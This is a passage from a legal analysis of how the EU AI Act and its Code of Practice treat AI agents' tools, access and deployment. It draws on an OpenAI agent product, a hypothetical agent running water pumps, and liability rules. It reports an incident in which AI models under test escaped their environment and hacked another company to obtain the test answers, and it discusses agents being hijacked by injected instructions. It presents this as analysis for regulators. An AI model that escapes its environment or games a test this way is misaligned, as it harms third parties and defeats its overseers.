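The exception for unchanged models does not contain the word "materially". On a literal reading, a provider loses the exception by adding a single tool, so the six-monthly report would cover additions that the provider had considered too small for an immediate update. A provider could object that this is absurd for a tool as simple as a calculator, and the Code's purpose-based rules of interpretation would probably support that objection. Older and cheaper models have no six-monthly schedule, even if customers run them as agents with broad access.

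### Similarly safe or safer models

A provider has fewer duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier model. The provider does not need to have independent evaluators test the new model before release, give them free access afterwards, or publish a summary of the Model Report. It must still complete the full assessment and explain in the report why the model qualifies.

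The comparison starts from a "safe reference model", which must either have been on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025 or have completed a full assessment with an acceptable result and a Model Report. The provider must know the reference model's characteristics well, including its affordances. The Code assumes this knowledge for the provider's own models. There must be no other reasonable grounds to consider the reference model's risks unacceptable.

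Under Appendix 2.2, the new model qualifies for a particular systemic risk if it meets three conditions:

- **Scenarios:** the provider does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the risk could arise.
- **Scores:** the model does no better than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
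- **Characteristics:** the provider knows of no difference, including in affordances and safeguards, that it could reasonably foresee materially increasing the risk.

Equal benchmark scores are therefore not enough. Suppose two versions of a model each answer 62 percent of a set of security questions correctly. One works only in a chat window, while the other has a terminal and can run as a thousand copies overnight. Their scores match because the benchmark doesn't involve tools, but the terminal and the extra copies could make a large attack much easier. The version with the terminal would probably fail the condition on characteristics, and perhaps the one on scenarios too.

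Because "model" means a single version in these comparisons, the version without the terminal could be a safe reference model that the version with the terminal fails to match, even if both have the same weights.

The provider makes the comparison separately for each risk, so access to a terminal could rule out the exemption for cyber offence but not necessarily for chemical and biological weapons. The condition on characteristics covers only known differences, but the provider must allow a wide enough safety margin for what it does not know. If a model stops qualifying as a reference model, the provider has six months to find another or to meet the full duties for the model that relied on it.

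### A personal agent with email, a browser and a wallet

OpenAI launched Dots, a set of "always-on" personal agents, on 29 September 2026 (OpenAI, *Introducing dots*). It put GPT-6 Astra, a model it had already released, into a new setup where each agent has its own computer in the cloud (TechSpot, *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*, 2026). The agents also have a browser and can work in email, Slack and more than 4,000 plugins (Foroudian, *Dots*, 2026). Users choose which tools their agent can reach and may require approval for certain actions.

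The setup changed again on 2 December. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that Dots can now sign in to websites with the user's stored passwords, and that US subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan can approve purchases in ChatGPT. OpenAI also plans to give each agent its own email address. The same day, OpenAI extended Dots to Plus subscribers worldwide and to the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), according to its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

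The table applies the Code's rules to these changes. It covers the questions any signatory in this position would face, not whether OpenAI has complied with the Code.

| Change | Rules it touches most directly | Where "materially" leaves room |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud computer and browser, in continuous use | Measure 7.6(2), on tools and inference compute; trigger points, if the provider defines them by affordances | Earlier tests may already have included a browser and long unsupervised runs |
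| Access to email and other apps | Measure 7.6(2); monitoring as part of the provider's own product (Measure 3.5) | Reading messages adds less risk than sending them without approval |
| Signing in with stored passwords | Measure 7.6(2); the condition on characteristics in Appendix 2.2 | A newspaper account matters less than a company's servers |
| Purchases, with approval | Measure 7.6(2) | The approval step limits the change, but removing it later would be another change |
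| More subscribers and more countries | Measure 7.6(3), on use | The Code sets no number of users |
| A planned email address | Measure 7.6(2), which also covers changes that "will" happen | An address that only receives forwarded messages differs from one that writes to strangers |

None of these changes is a systemic risk in itself, so the provider has to ask how each one affects a particular risk. For GPT-6 Astra, the obvious risk to consider is cyber offence. OpenAI's system card states that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Giving the model a computer and passwords is therefore directly relevant to this risk. But if the provider had already tested the model with stronger tools and fewer safeguards than the product has, it could reasonably conclude that its original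 justification still holds.

Continuous operation can also increase risk without any change in the model's behaviour. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 percent of attempts to hijack it through instructions hidden in outside content. If each attack has a 0.21 percent chance of success, an assistant exposed to ten attacks has about a 2 percent chance of being hijacked at least once. For an agent that reads websites and email all day and is exposed to 500 attacks, the chance is about 65 percent. This assumes that attacks are independent and that real attacks resemble those in the tests, and many successful hijacks would do little harm. Even so, a justification based only on the success rate per attack would not account for the much larger number of attacks.

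If users can switch approval requirements on and off, the level of oversight changes thousands of times a day, and no provider could update its report each time. A provider that tested the least supervised setting before release needs a new assessment only if it adds a setting with even less supervision or finds that people use existing settings in ways it had not assumed.

Where the provider launches a change also matters. The Act defines making a model available by reference to the EU market, so the rule that the assessment must come before release applies most clearly to the December launch in Europe. The rule may not yet apply to a feature available only in the United States, such as the purchases for Plus subscribers. Such a feature could still give the provider grounds for an update within a reasonable time, since an agent used in the United States can attack a network in Europe. Ortiz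 attributes the delay in Europe to regulatory approvals without naming them, and the Code contains no approval procedure.

On launch day, OpenAI added an appendix on Dots to the GPT-6 Astra system card, describing the agents as built on existing model and agent capabilities. The card is public and separate from the Model Report that goes to the AI Office. A signatory could use a similar description to argue that a launch changes nothing material, but the argument would be weak if no single product had combined those capabilities before. For example, the fraudulent invoice in setup B is dangerous only when one agent has access to both email and payments.

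A developer can treat a model's setup as a source of new risk. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card*, from July 2025, explains that the company added safeguards to address "broader user reach and terminal access". But this example does not isolate the effect of the setup, because OpenAI described ChatGPT agent as both a new model and a new combination of tools.

### Tools that customers add

A provider that adds a tool itself can finish the assessment before release, but when a customer adds one, the provider may find out much later. Customers can now build agents much like OpenAI's Dots. *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026), a Chinese account of the launch event, reports that OpenAI also published the code of the agent framework behind Dots that day and gave developers a way to let models operate a computer.

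When a customer adds a tool, the relevant ground for an update is Measure 7.6(3), because an integration has changed. The provider has not deliberately changed anything, so it only has to complete the update within a reasonable time after it becomes aware of the grounds. Suppose the engineering firm in setup C connects its agent to the water utility's pumps in March. The provider reads about it in September, decides that the change is material, and finishes its update in November. By then the agent has run for eight months under an assessment that did not consider this connection, and the provider may not have broken any rule.

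Sometimes both the provider and its customers play a part in adding a tool. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* reports that business customers can attach their own tools to ChatGPT through custom connectors. Offering the connectors is a deliberate change by the provider. It cannot know in advance which tools customers will attach, but it can test the model beforehand with a range of invented tools, some of them dangerous or badly described. It would learn that a customer had later attached a particular tool only through monitoring or from the customer.

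How much a provider can learn from monitoring depends on how the customer connects the model. Software that uses an API usually sends the model a list of the tools it may call, so the provider could see a tool named "set pump pressure" in its logs, if its privacy commitments allow it to look. If the customer's software instead turns the model's ordinary text into commands, the logs may show only questions about water pressure. If the customer has downloaded the weights and runs the model on its own servers, the provider has no logs and may learn about the pumps from a news report, after an accident, or not at all.

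## Where does the Code leave affordances out?

A provider may have to update its Model Report because of a new tool, but other provisions in the chapter by Samwald and colleagues mention only capabilities, or capabilities and propensities. The most important omission of affordances is in Measure 4.1, which governs how a provider decides whether a model's risks are acceptable.

### Provisions that name affordances and provisions that do not

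| Subject | Provision that names affordances | Parallel provision that does not |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a systemic risk | Appendix 1.3.3 lists them among possible sources of risk | Appendix 1.2.1 requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities |
| Judging the model | Measure 3.2 includes them among the things to evaluate | Measure 4.1 requires risk tiers based on capabilities; propensities and other metrics are optional |
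| Changes that prompt a review | Measure 7.6(2), for the Model Report | Measure 1.3(3), for the Framework, gives changed capabilities and propensities as an example |
| Describing models to the AI Office | Measure 7.1(1), for the current model | Measure 7.3(4)(b), for future versions |
| When to do more | Measure 1.2 lets trigger points for tests depend on them | Measure 6.2 lets security grow in stages with capabilities |
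| Protection against intruders | Appendix 1.3.3 lists weak security with the affordances | Measure 6.1 ties the security goal to "at least" the models' capabilities |
| Comparing two models | Appendix 2.2(3), for "similarly safe or safer" models | Commitment 6 exempts models less capable than one that anyone can download |

Some of these omissions matter little. Measure 1.3 requires a provider to review its Framework when there are reasonable grounds to believe that it is no longer adequate, and gives a material change in a model's capabilities or propensities as one example. Letting an existing model make payments may change neither. But the provider must also review the Framework every 12 months, and that review must consider how people use its models and how it expects them to be used over the next year. The review would therefore cover the payments, though possibly many months late.

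The forecast in the Model Report covers the next six months. Suppose a provider plans to improve its model's coding in April and connect the same model to users' bank accounts in June. Measure 7.3(4)(b) requires the provider to describe how future versions may differ in capabilities and propensities, so it has to mention the coding but not the bank accounts. It might describe the connection in the separate entry on the model's expected use. If it does not, and it considers the connection too minor for an early update, the AI Office may learn of it only after the launch.

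Under Measure 6.1, a signatory decides which attackers its security must withstand. It must include "non-state external threats", which the glossary describes as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, and consider "other expected threat actors". A model that can read the email of thousands of companies is a more attractive target than an equally capable model in a chat window. A careful provider would therefore ask whom that access might attract, but the only factor the Measure requires it to consider is the model's capabilities.

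Commitment 6 exempts a provider from the Code's security measures if its model is less capable than at least one model with downloadable weights. This makes sense for theft, since a thief would gain nothing better than the downloadable model, but less sense for other intrusions. If an engineering firm has connected the model to the pumps of 300 water utilities, an intruder on the provider's servers could change the model's standing instructions. Even a fairly weak model could then do serious damage, because it already has access to the pumps.

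### Tiers measure what a model can do

Under Measure 4.1, a signatory defines at least one kind of systemic risk tier for each risk it has identified. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. They are "defined in terms of model capabilities" and may also include propensities, risk estimates or "other suitable metrics".

For cyber offence, a provider might set the first tier at a model that helps beginners write malicious code and the second at one that breaks into well-defended networks unaided. A model that reaches only the first tier stays there whether the provider sells it to 500 companies or offers it to 50 million people. But if one customer in 100,000 is a criminal, the 50 million people include about 500 criminals, while the chance that the 500 companies include even one is about 0.5 percent.

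The provider could distinguish the two releases by adding a risk estimate to the tier, such as the expected number of successful attacks per year, but its tiers meet the requirements without one.

A signatory may use other criteria instead of tiers only if tiers are unsuitable and the risk is not one of the four specified risks. For example, a provider worried about accidents in the water supply could decide that no more than 20 utilities may run its agent without human approval. For the four specified risks, signatories must use tiers based on capabilities, and a limit on affordances can only supplement them.

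The tiers also determine which safeguards the provider plans in its Framework and its estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. If its tiers depend only on capabilities, the provider can plan a hundredfold increase in users without changing the planned safeguards or the estimate.

### Do affordances only help to find risks?

These provisions can be read in two ways. On the narrow reading, affordances help a provider find risks, and capabilities then determine whether those risks are acceptable. On the broad reading, affordances matter throughout the decision.

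European lawyers usually interpret a rule by its wording, context and purpose. They also consider proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should have a practical effect. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) applies these methods to Commitment 8, which concerns who in a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. The methods are just as useful for interpreting Measure 4.1.

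The Code's wording on tiers supports the narrow reading. Capabilities are compulsory and everything else is optional, and the options it names include propensities but not affordances. Appendix 1.3 also presents its sources of risk "for the purpose of systemic risk identification", which suggests that their role ends once the provider has identified the risks.

But the tiers are only part of the decision. Measure 4.1 also requires the signatory to consider at least the information it gathered while identifying and analysing the risks, which often includes information about affordances. The signatory must justify why its use of the tiers ensures that the risks are acceptable. It must also allow a safety margin for uncertainties and possible changes in "systemic risk sources". The Code's example is a capability that improves after the assessment, but the glossary entry for the term refers to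 Appendix 1.3, which also lists affordances.

Because the drafters named affordances in some lists but not in others, a provider could argue that the omissions were deliberate. But under Measure 7.6 a new tool can undermine the provider's justification for accepting the risks, which it could not do if affordances had no part in that justification. Similarly, Measure 4.2 lets a provider respond to an unacceptable risk by restricting the model's release, which would be pointless if distribution made no difference to whether the risk was acceptable.

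The chapter's aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk guides its interpretation under recital (i) and favours the broad reading. A provider would assess and mitigate that risk badly if it ignored how many criminals could reach its model or whether anyone checked the model's actions. *Effet utile* also supports the broad reading, since drafters who wanted a margin only for better capabilities could have written "capabilities" instead of "systemic risk sources". Proportionality limits what this reading requires. A provider can't be expected to know every customer's approval settings, but it can consider the settings it offers.

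The broad reading therefore better describes the decision as a whole, but "may additionally" still doesn't mean "must". A signatory may base all its tiers on capabilities, as long as it also explains why the model's tools, users and level of oversight don't make the risk unacceptable. If that explanation is missing, the AI Office would do better to challenge the signatory's justification than its tiers.

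Other lawyers may weigh these arguments differently. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), Christoph Winter, the commentary's general editor, says that many of the most consequential provisions in the Act's rules for general-purpose models have more than one reasonable interpretation.

### What testing can capture

A provider that bases its tiers on capabilities might reply that good capability tests already account for affordances. Its tests under Appendix 3.2 include strong tools and enough computing power, so a model that becomes dangerous with a tool would score higher and might move up a tier.

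For tools and computing power, this is a good answer. In the earlier worked example, a checking tool raised the chance of completing a ten-step task from 11 to 66 percent. A provider that tested the model with the tool would see the higher figure. If it tested without the tool and added a safety margin of ten percentage points, it would still greatly underestimate the model's chance of success.

The answer is much weaker for scale, human oversight and distribution.

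Testers can run a hundred copies of a model in a simulated network, but the effects of large-scale use also depend on how much the outside world can cope with. Suppose a model breaks into 5 percent of the hospitals it attacks, and a national response team can help 20 hospitals a week. If criminals attack 100 hospitals in a week, the team can help all five victims. If they attack 2,000 with the same success rate, there are 100 victims and 80 have to wait.

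Testers can measure what a model does without human oversight by leaving people out of the test, as AISI did in its cyber ranges. Measuring how well oversight works in a real office is harder. An employee who has to approve 200 payments a day may stop reading them partway through the day. Measure 3.2 mentions "human uplift studies", which usually compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help. A provider could run a similar experiment on people who approve an agent's actions, but the result might not apply to a busier office or to less experienced staff.

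Distribution is largely a business decision, and tests of the model cannot show who will sign up. The provider's customer records and sales plans are better evidence, and the provider can use them when it estimates the probability and severity of harm under Measure 3.4. If it bases its decision about the risk only on test scores and capability tiers, that decision will not account for the number and kind of users.

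### When the setup is the main danger

Appendix 1.2.1 sets a more basic limit by repeating the Act's requirement that a systemic risk be "specific to high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A danger that comes mainly from a model's setup may therefore not count as a systemic risk.

How much this excludes depends on the word "specific". Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, consider three meanings:

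- The *kind* of risk exists only with the most advanced models. This would exclude a great deal, since older models can already help with cyberattacks and disinformation.
- The *level* of risk is significantly higher with the most advanced models. Older models may give a would-be attacker some help, but the newest ones give much more.
- The risk comes from a capability that the most advanced models have, even if other models have it too. Writing text would be enough, so false information and large-scale discrimination could count.

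Hacker and colleagues would like the law to be more open but conclude that the interpretation based on the level of risk prevails. That interpretation fits the Act's definition of risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, and Recital 110's statement that systemic risks increase with capabilities. The Commission's guidelines and the Code's list of capabilities also count against including ordinary abilities such as writing text.

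Applying this meaning to affordances requires comparing a frontier model with a weaker one in the same setup. Suppose utilities let an AI agent run their pumps without approval. If the weaker model would cause 12 serious accidents a year and the frontier model 10, the danger comes from the missing approval step and is not specific to frontier capabilities. If only the frontier model could find a way past the pumps' safety controls, the risk would be specific to frontier capabilities.

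The setup can also change the result of the comparison. In the worked example, the checking tool widened the gap in overall success rates between the model that succeeds at 80 percent of steps and the one that succeeds at 50 percent from about 11 to about 61 percentage points, so the risk looks more specific to the stronger model. But the stronger model was about 110 times as likely to succeed without the tool and only about 12 times as likely with it, which suggests the opposite. Hacker and colleagues require a "significant" increase in risk, and the Code does not specify how to measure one.

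The exclusion can cover serious harms. xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people at scale on the social network X without their consent. Hacker and colleagues call this a nearly perfect example of a risk from building a model into a platform. Appendix 1.1 names such images among the harms signatories must consider when they first list possible risks. But less advanced image models can also produce them, so a provider could drop the risk from its list at the next step.

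Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, sees a "blind spot" in the Act's separation of models from systems. He points out that a model trained with computing power below the Act's threshold could still pose a systemic risk if a company built it into critical infrastructure, while some larger models might pose none. The smaller model's developer would not have to meet the systemic-risk duties unless the Commission designated the model as posing systemic risk.

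One reasonable argument for the limit is that if a weaker model would be just as dangerous in the same setup, requiring more of the frontier developer would achieve little, because the customer could switch to the weaker model. Rules for the company that builds the system would address the danger more directly. This argument is less persuasive when customers give a model control of pumps because they trust it as a frontier model, since they might never have given a weaker model the same access.

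The limit also matters less for the four specified risks, because a provider must assess them regardless. For example, it must assess loss of control even if the danger comes mostly from missing oversight. For other risks, an affordance can still be a source of systemic risk when combined with a frontier capability.

### What the provider does not have to know

Several duties depend on what a provider actually knows about its customers' products. Its tests have to reflect the integrations of similar models only if these are "known to the Signatory", and it has to document the integrations of its own model only "insofar as the Signatory is aware" of them. The deadline for updating a Model Report also depends on when the provider learns of the reason for the update, and the deadlines for reporting serious incidents in Measure 9.3 start when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement.

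A provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but the deadline runs from when it learns of its model's involvement. Suppose a pump agent cuts off a city's water on 3 May, and the engineering firm spends weeks looking for a mechanical fault. If the firm tells the model's provider on 20 June, the first report is due on 22 June, 50 days after the accident. Measure 9.3 also applies if the provider suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the disruption, but in this example it had no reason to suspect that before 20 June.

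Recital (b) and Measure 7.2(2) are stricter because they refer to what is "reasonably foreseeable", which includes things a careful provider would have expected even if this one did not. A provider that knows utilities use AI agents can hardly claim that a connection to pumps was unforeseeable. But it only has to foresee this kind of use, not know which utilities have connected the model or whether anyone approves its commands.

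The Code encourages providers to learn more about how their models are used, but no Measure requires them to ask customers which tools they have connected. In recital (e), signatories recognise the importance of cooperating with downstream providers, possibly through information-sharing agreements. Under Measure 9.1, signatories must make it easier for downstream providers and their users to report serious incidents. Recital (j) notes that information about an incident's causes may be lost by the time a provider learns of it, so the provider needs to track relevant information beforehand.

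### Models at work inside the company

A provider can know exactly what access its models have on its own network, but the Code leaves a gap in when the provider must assess the risks. Measure 1.2 requires a full risk assessment "at least before placing the model on the market", and employees may use a model for months before then. During that time, the model may write code and run experiments with access to the company's servers, data and other models.

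Many of the Code's duties already apply in this period:

- The provider runs lighter tests at trigger points, one of which could be the start of internal use.
- Under Measure 4.2, it may continue to develop or use the model only if the risks are acceptable. The glossary's definition of "use" includes use by the signatory itself.
- It must have appropriate safety and security measures in place. The glossary's definition of "insider threats" includes AI models with access to sensitive resources.
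- It must track and report serious incidents.

The provider does not yet have to send the AI Office a Model Report or carry out the full assessment, which includes tests that meet the standards of Appendix 3. Post-market monitoring starts only when the model goes on the market. If the provider never releases the model, the deadline in Measure 1.2 never applies.

This fits poorly with Measure 4.2. A provider can't seriously determine that the risks of internal use are acceptable without assessing them, and Measure 4.1 requires the determination to take identification and analysis of the risks into account. Read in light of the chapter's purpose, the Code therefore requires a substantial assessment before a company gives a powerful internal model broad access. A provider that waited could still cite the explicit deadline in Measure 1.2 and the lighter tests it had run in the meantime.

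In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI (2026), the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure how good they were at cyberattacks. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models exploited a previously unknown flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face to obtain the solutions to the test. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend.

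Nobody had given the models internet access. They acquired this affordance themselves, so a list of the tools and connections OpenAI had provided would not have included it. In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, the attack was a reachable capability. A provider that assessed only the access it had granted would have underestimated the risk.

The test conditions also contributed to the danger. OpenAI reduced the safeguards and allowed substantial computing power, and the Code calls for much the same conditions when providers test a model's maximum capabilities. Appendix 3.4 states that giving testers deeper access can put the model's security at risk, and requires appropriate security measures. The sandboxes in Appendix 4.4 are meant only to stop a model from copying itself. The provider's general duty to have appropriate safety measures would therefore have to cover a model that attacks another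 company without copying its weights.

OpenAI has since deactivated the prototype and restricted access to it. Under a literal reading of Measure 1.2, the model would not have needed a full assessment because the company never planned to release it.

It is also uncertain whether the Act covers such a model. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Under Recital 97, a company's own model does not count as on the market if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could rely on both passages for a research prototype, but it is hard to call a model's use purely internal once the model has broken into another company's servers.

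The Commission gained its enforcement powers days after the incident (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about hacking incidents involving their models, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. By October the EU was investigating both companies, and Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the case raised the question whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disputed how far the Act reaches.

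OpenAI also told the AI Office about the incident, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026). The paper argues that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. The case for a duty to report is stronger because GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, was involved. If the unreleased prototype had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that the Act's rules for models on the market did not apply.

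## Who is responsible for affordances that another company adds?

In setup C, an engineering firm builds another company's model into an agent and connects it to a water utility's pumps. The firm chose the connection and knows how it works, but the Code binds only the model's provider. Any duties the firm has come from the AI Act's rules for AI systems and from other laws.

The Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's FAQ, an agent typically contains at least a general-purpose model and is itself an AI system, because it usually has some form of interface. The Commission says "typically" because people use the word "agent" for different kinds of software. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) points out that when an agent is built on another company's model, the Act therefore regulates two things, the model and the system. The developer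 is responsible for the model, and the agent's provider and deployer are responsible for the system.

In setup C, the engineering firm is normally the agent's provider and the utility its deployer. But the definition of a provider, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also covers an organisation that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. A utility that orders a pump agent and runs it under its own name could therefore be the provider, even if it wrote none of the software.

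### What the model provider must tell the firm

Article 53(1)(b) requires the model provider to document the model's capabilities and limitations well enough for a company that builds on the model to meet its own duties under the Act. The provider may still protect its trade secrets.

Annex XII of the Act sets the minimum content of the documentation, which includes the acceptable use policy, the means of integration, the kinds of system the model can go into and, where applicable, how the model can interact with outside hardware or software. The engineering firm should therefore learn that the model can call external tools and how to connect them. The annex does not require test results for particular tools. If the provider knows that the model sometimes confuses units of pressure, the general duty to explain limitations should cover that, and the firm could then add a check before each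 command goes to a pump.

Article 53(1)(b) requires the model provider to give information to the firm, but it doesn't require the firm to report back that it has connected the model to pumps. This is one reason model providers know little about integrations. Providers of free and open-source models don't have to provide this information unless the model poses systemic risk.

If the agent is high-risk, Article 25(4) also requires its provider and the companies that supply its model, tools and other components to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models. Read literally, the article requires a developer that publishes its weights to have a written agreement with a firm it may never have heard of. A standard licence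 might count as one, although it would be unlikely to specify technical access for a particular customer.

### When the pump agent counts as high-risk

An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I. It is also high-risk if it has a use listed in Annex III, such as being a safety component in the supply of water. Recital 55 of the Act gives the monitoring of water pressure as an example.

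The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the AI Act, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Systems used solely for non-safety purposes such as performance optimisation or automation no longer qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The engineering firm could describe its agent as an optimisation tool that saves electricity by running the pumps at cheaper hours, but the agent would probably still be high-risk if a wrong command could burst a main or cut off a hospital's water.

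If the agent could only read pump data and suggest a schedule, a person would have to act on a bad suggestion before it caused harm, and the firm would have a better case that the agent is not high-risk. Whether the agent can control the pumps or only read their data can therefore decide which rules apply, although the Act does not use the word "affordance" here.

According to the European Commission, the provider of a high-risk system needs a risk management system, logs, good data governance and human oversight. The provider also has to register the system in an EU database and give deployers instructions for use. Nannini and colleagues advise providers of agents to start with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. For the pump agent, much of this inventory would list its affordances. Nannini and colleagues also conclude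 that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026 according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), postponed them:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III, such as safety components in the water supply | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
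| Products and their safety components under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament and Council gave late technical standards and late national authorities as the reasons. According to the European Parliament's research note, by October 2026 European standards bodies had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

Under Article 111(2), systems already on the market by a cut-off date also remain exempt until their design changes significantly. Letting an agent control pumps when it previously only read their sensors would probably be such a change. For systems intended for public authorities, which could include some municipal utilities, the exemption ends in August 2030 even without such a change.

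### General-purpose agents

Many agents have no single purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, deal with general-purpose AI *systems*, meaning finished products with many uses. If a provider presents such a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, especially where its functions make them feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

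Suppose a company sells an office agent "for any task in your business" and gives it access to email, files and a calendar. A customer could ask it to rank job applicants, which is a high-risk use. Under the draft, if the company's advertising showed the agent sorting CVs, the agent would count as high-risk even if the terms of service banned recruitment. To avoid this, the company would have to exclude the use clearly in all its materials.

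The guidelines would not bind the courts. The consultation ran until 23 July. *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, forecast a final version by the end of the year. The Commission was also preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which covers companies that change someone else's system.

### When a customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25(1), another company takes over the duties of a high-risk system's provider if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies the system, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

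A change in affordances can be a substantial modification. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Suppose the engineering firm assessed its agent on the assumption that an operator approves each command. If the utility removes the approval step, the change affects human oversight, a high-risk requirement, so the utility could become the provider and need a new assessment. If the firm had assessed the agent without the approval step, the utility's change would not have this effect.

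Under Article 25(2), when another company becomes the provider of a system, the original provider stops being the provider of that specific system but has to cooperate closely with the new one. As amended in 2026, the article expressly includes in this cooperation documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access for testing. The European Parliament and Council also made breaches of Article 25(2) and 25(4) punishable by fines as high as those for model providers.

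These rules have two limits for setup C. First, Article 25(2) concerns a company that already offered an AI *system*. If the engineering firm starts from a bare model, it is the agent's provider from the beginning, so the provider role does not transfer. The model's developer must then give it documentation under Article 53 and help under the written agreement. If the firm instead takes a ready-made agent, like the one in setup B, and connects it to the pumps, it becomes the new provider and can ask the agent's maker for help.

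Second, the agent's maker can avoid the duty to cooperate by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, and makers of general-purpose agents have good reason to put this in their terms. The engineering firm could still connect the agent to the pumps, but it would have to assess the agent without the maker's list of known failures. The firm might then do better to choose another agent, so a maker that wants industrial customers has a commercial reason to cooperate.

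### Three ways to connect a model

How much a model provider knows and controls depends on how other companies use its model.

| | The model provider builds the agent | A customer connects through an API | A customer runs downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the affordances | The provider knows the options it offers; deployers know their own settings | The customer; the provider may see some tools in its logs | The customer |
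| Who can change them | The provider, and deployers within the settings on offer | The customer; the provider can only limit or end access to the model | The customer |
| Who must assess them | The provider, for systemic risk and for any high-risk use | The model provider, as far as it knows or can foresee them; the customer, if the agent is high-risk | The model provider, mainly before release; the customer, if the agent is high-risk |
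| Who supervises | Mostly the AI Office | The AI Office for the model, usually a national authority for the agent | The AI Office for the model, usually a national authority for the agent |

Since the 2026 amendments, the AI Office alone supervises most agents provided by the developer of the underlying model or by another company in the same group. It can demand information, inspect business premises, copy records, question staff, and order a company to give access to its AI systems and explain them. It can make a company's commitments binding. It can also impose fines, and daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily income or turnover until the company complies.

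The Office may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act. That Act also contains the rules for models, so the Office could presumably inspect an agent and compare the tools it finds with the affordances in the provider's Model Report.

One exception to the AI Office's powers covers safety components in critical infrastructure. If the model's developer built the pump agent itself, a national authority would supervise the agent and the AI Office would supervise only the model. The Office's powers over agents also don't extend to outside deployers. If a travel agency turns off the confirmation step in an agent made by the model's own provider, a national authority supervises the agency and the AI Office supervises the provider. If the national authority suspects the agent's provider of an infringement, it can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office must answer within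 four months.

When a customer such as the engineering firm connects through an API, the model provider can suspend the account or train the model to refuse certain tasks, but it cannot add an approval step to the customer's software. The firm can add one, but the Act requires it to assess the pump connection only if the agent is high-risk. If the provider finds a dangerous tool in its logs, it can warn the firm.

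When a customer runs downloaded weights, the developer can do little after release, so its earlier assessment matters more. If the engineering firm removes the model's safeguards and its agent is high-risk, the firm has to assess the result. If someone releases a complete agent under a free and open-source licence, Article 2(12) exempts the agent from the Act unless it is high-risk, banned or subject to the transparency rules.

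The Act's new ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, which has applied since 2 December 2026, reflects these differences in control. In a recital, the European Parliament and Council suggest that companies which keep effective control of a system, for example through a web interface, could track and report misuse. When people get round the safeguards, the measures expected of a provider depend on how it released the system, including whether the release was open-source. The same approach would suit other affordances, though provider oversight would be weakest for models that anyone can download and modify.

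### The gap

A recruitment agent that reads CVs and schedules interviews is high-risk under the Act because of its purpose. The examples of Nannini and colleagues show that agents with far more dangerous access may not be:

| Agent | What it can typically reach | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Applicant records, email, calendars | Yes |
| Accounting | Invoices, accounting software, banking interfaces | Only for certain uses, such as judging creditworthiness |
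| Coding | Code repositories, a terminal, cloud servers | Not for writing and deploying code as such |

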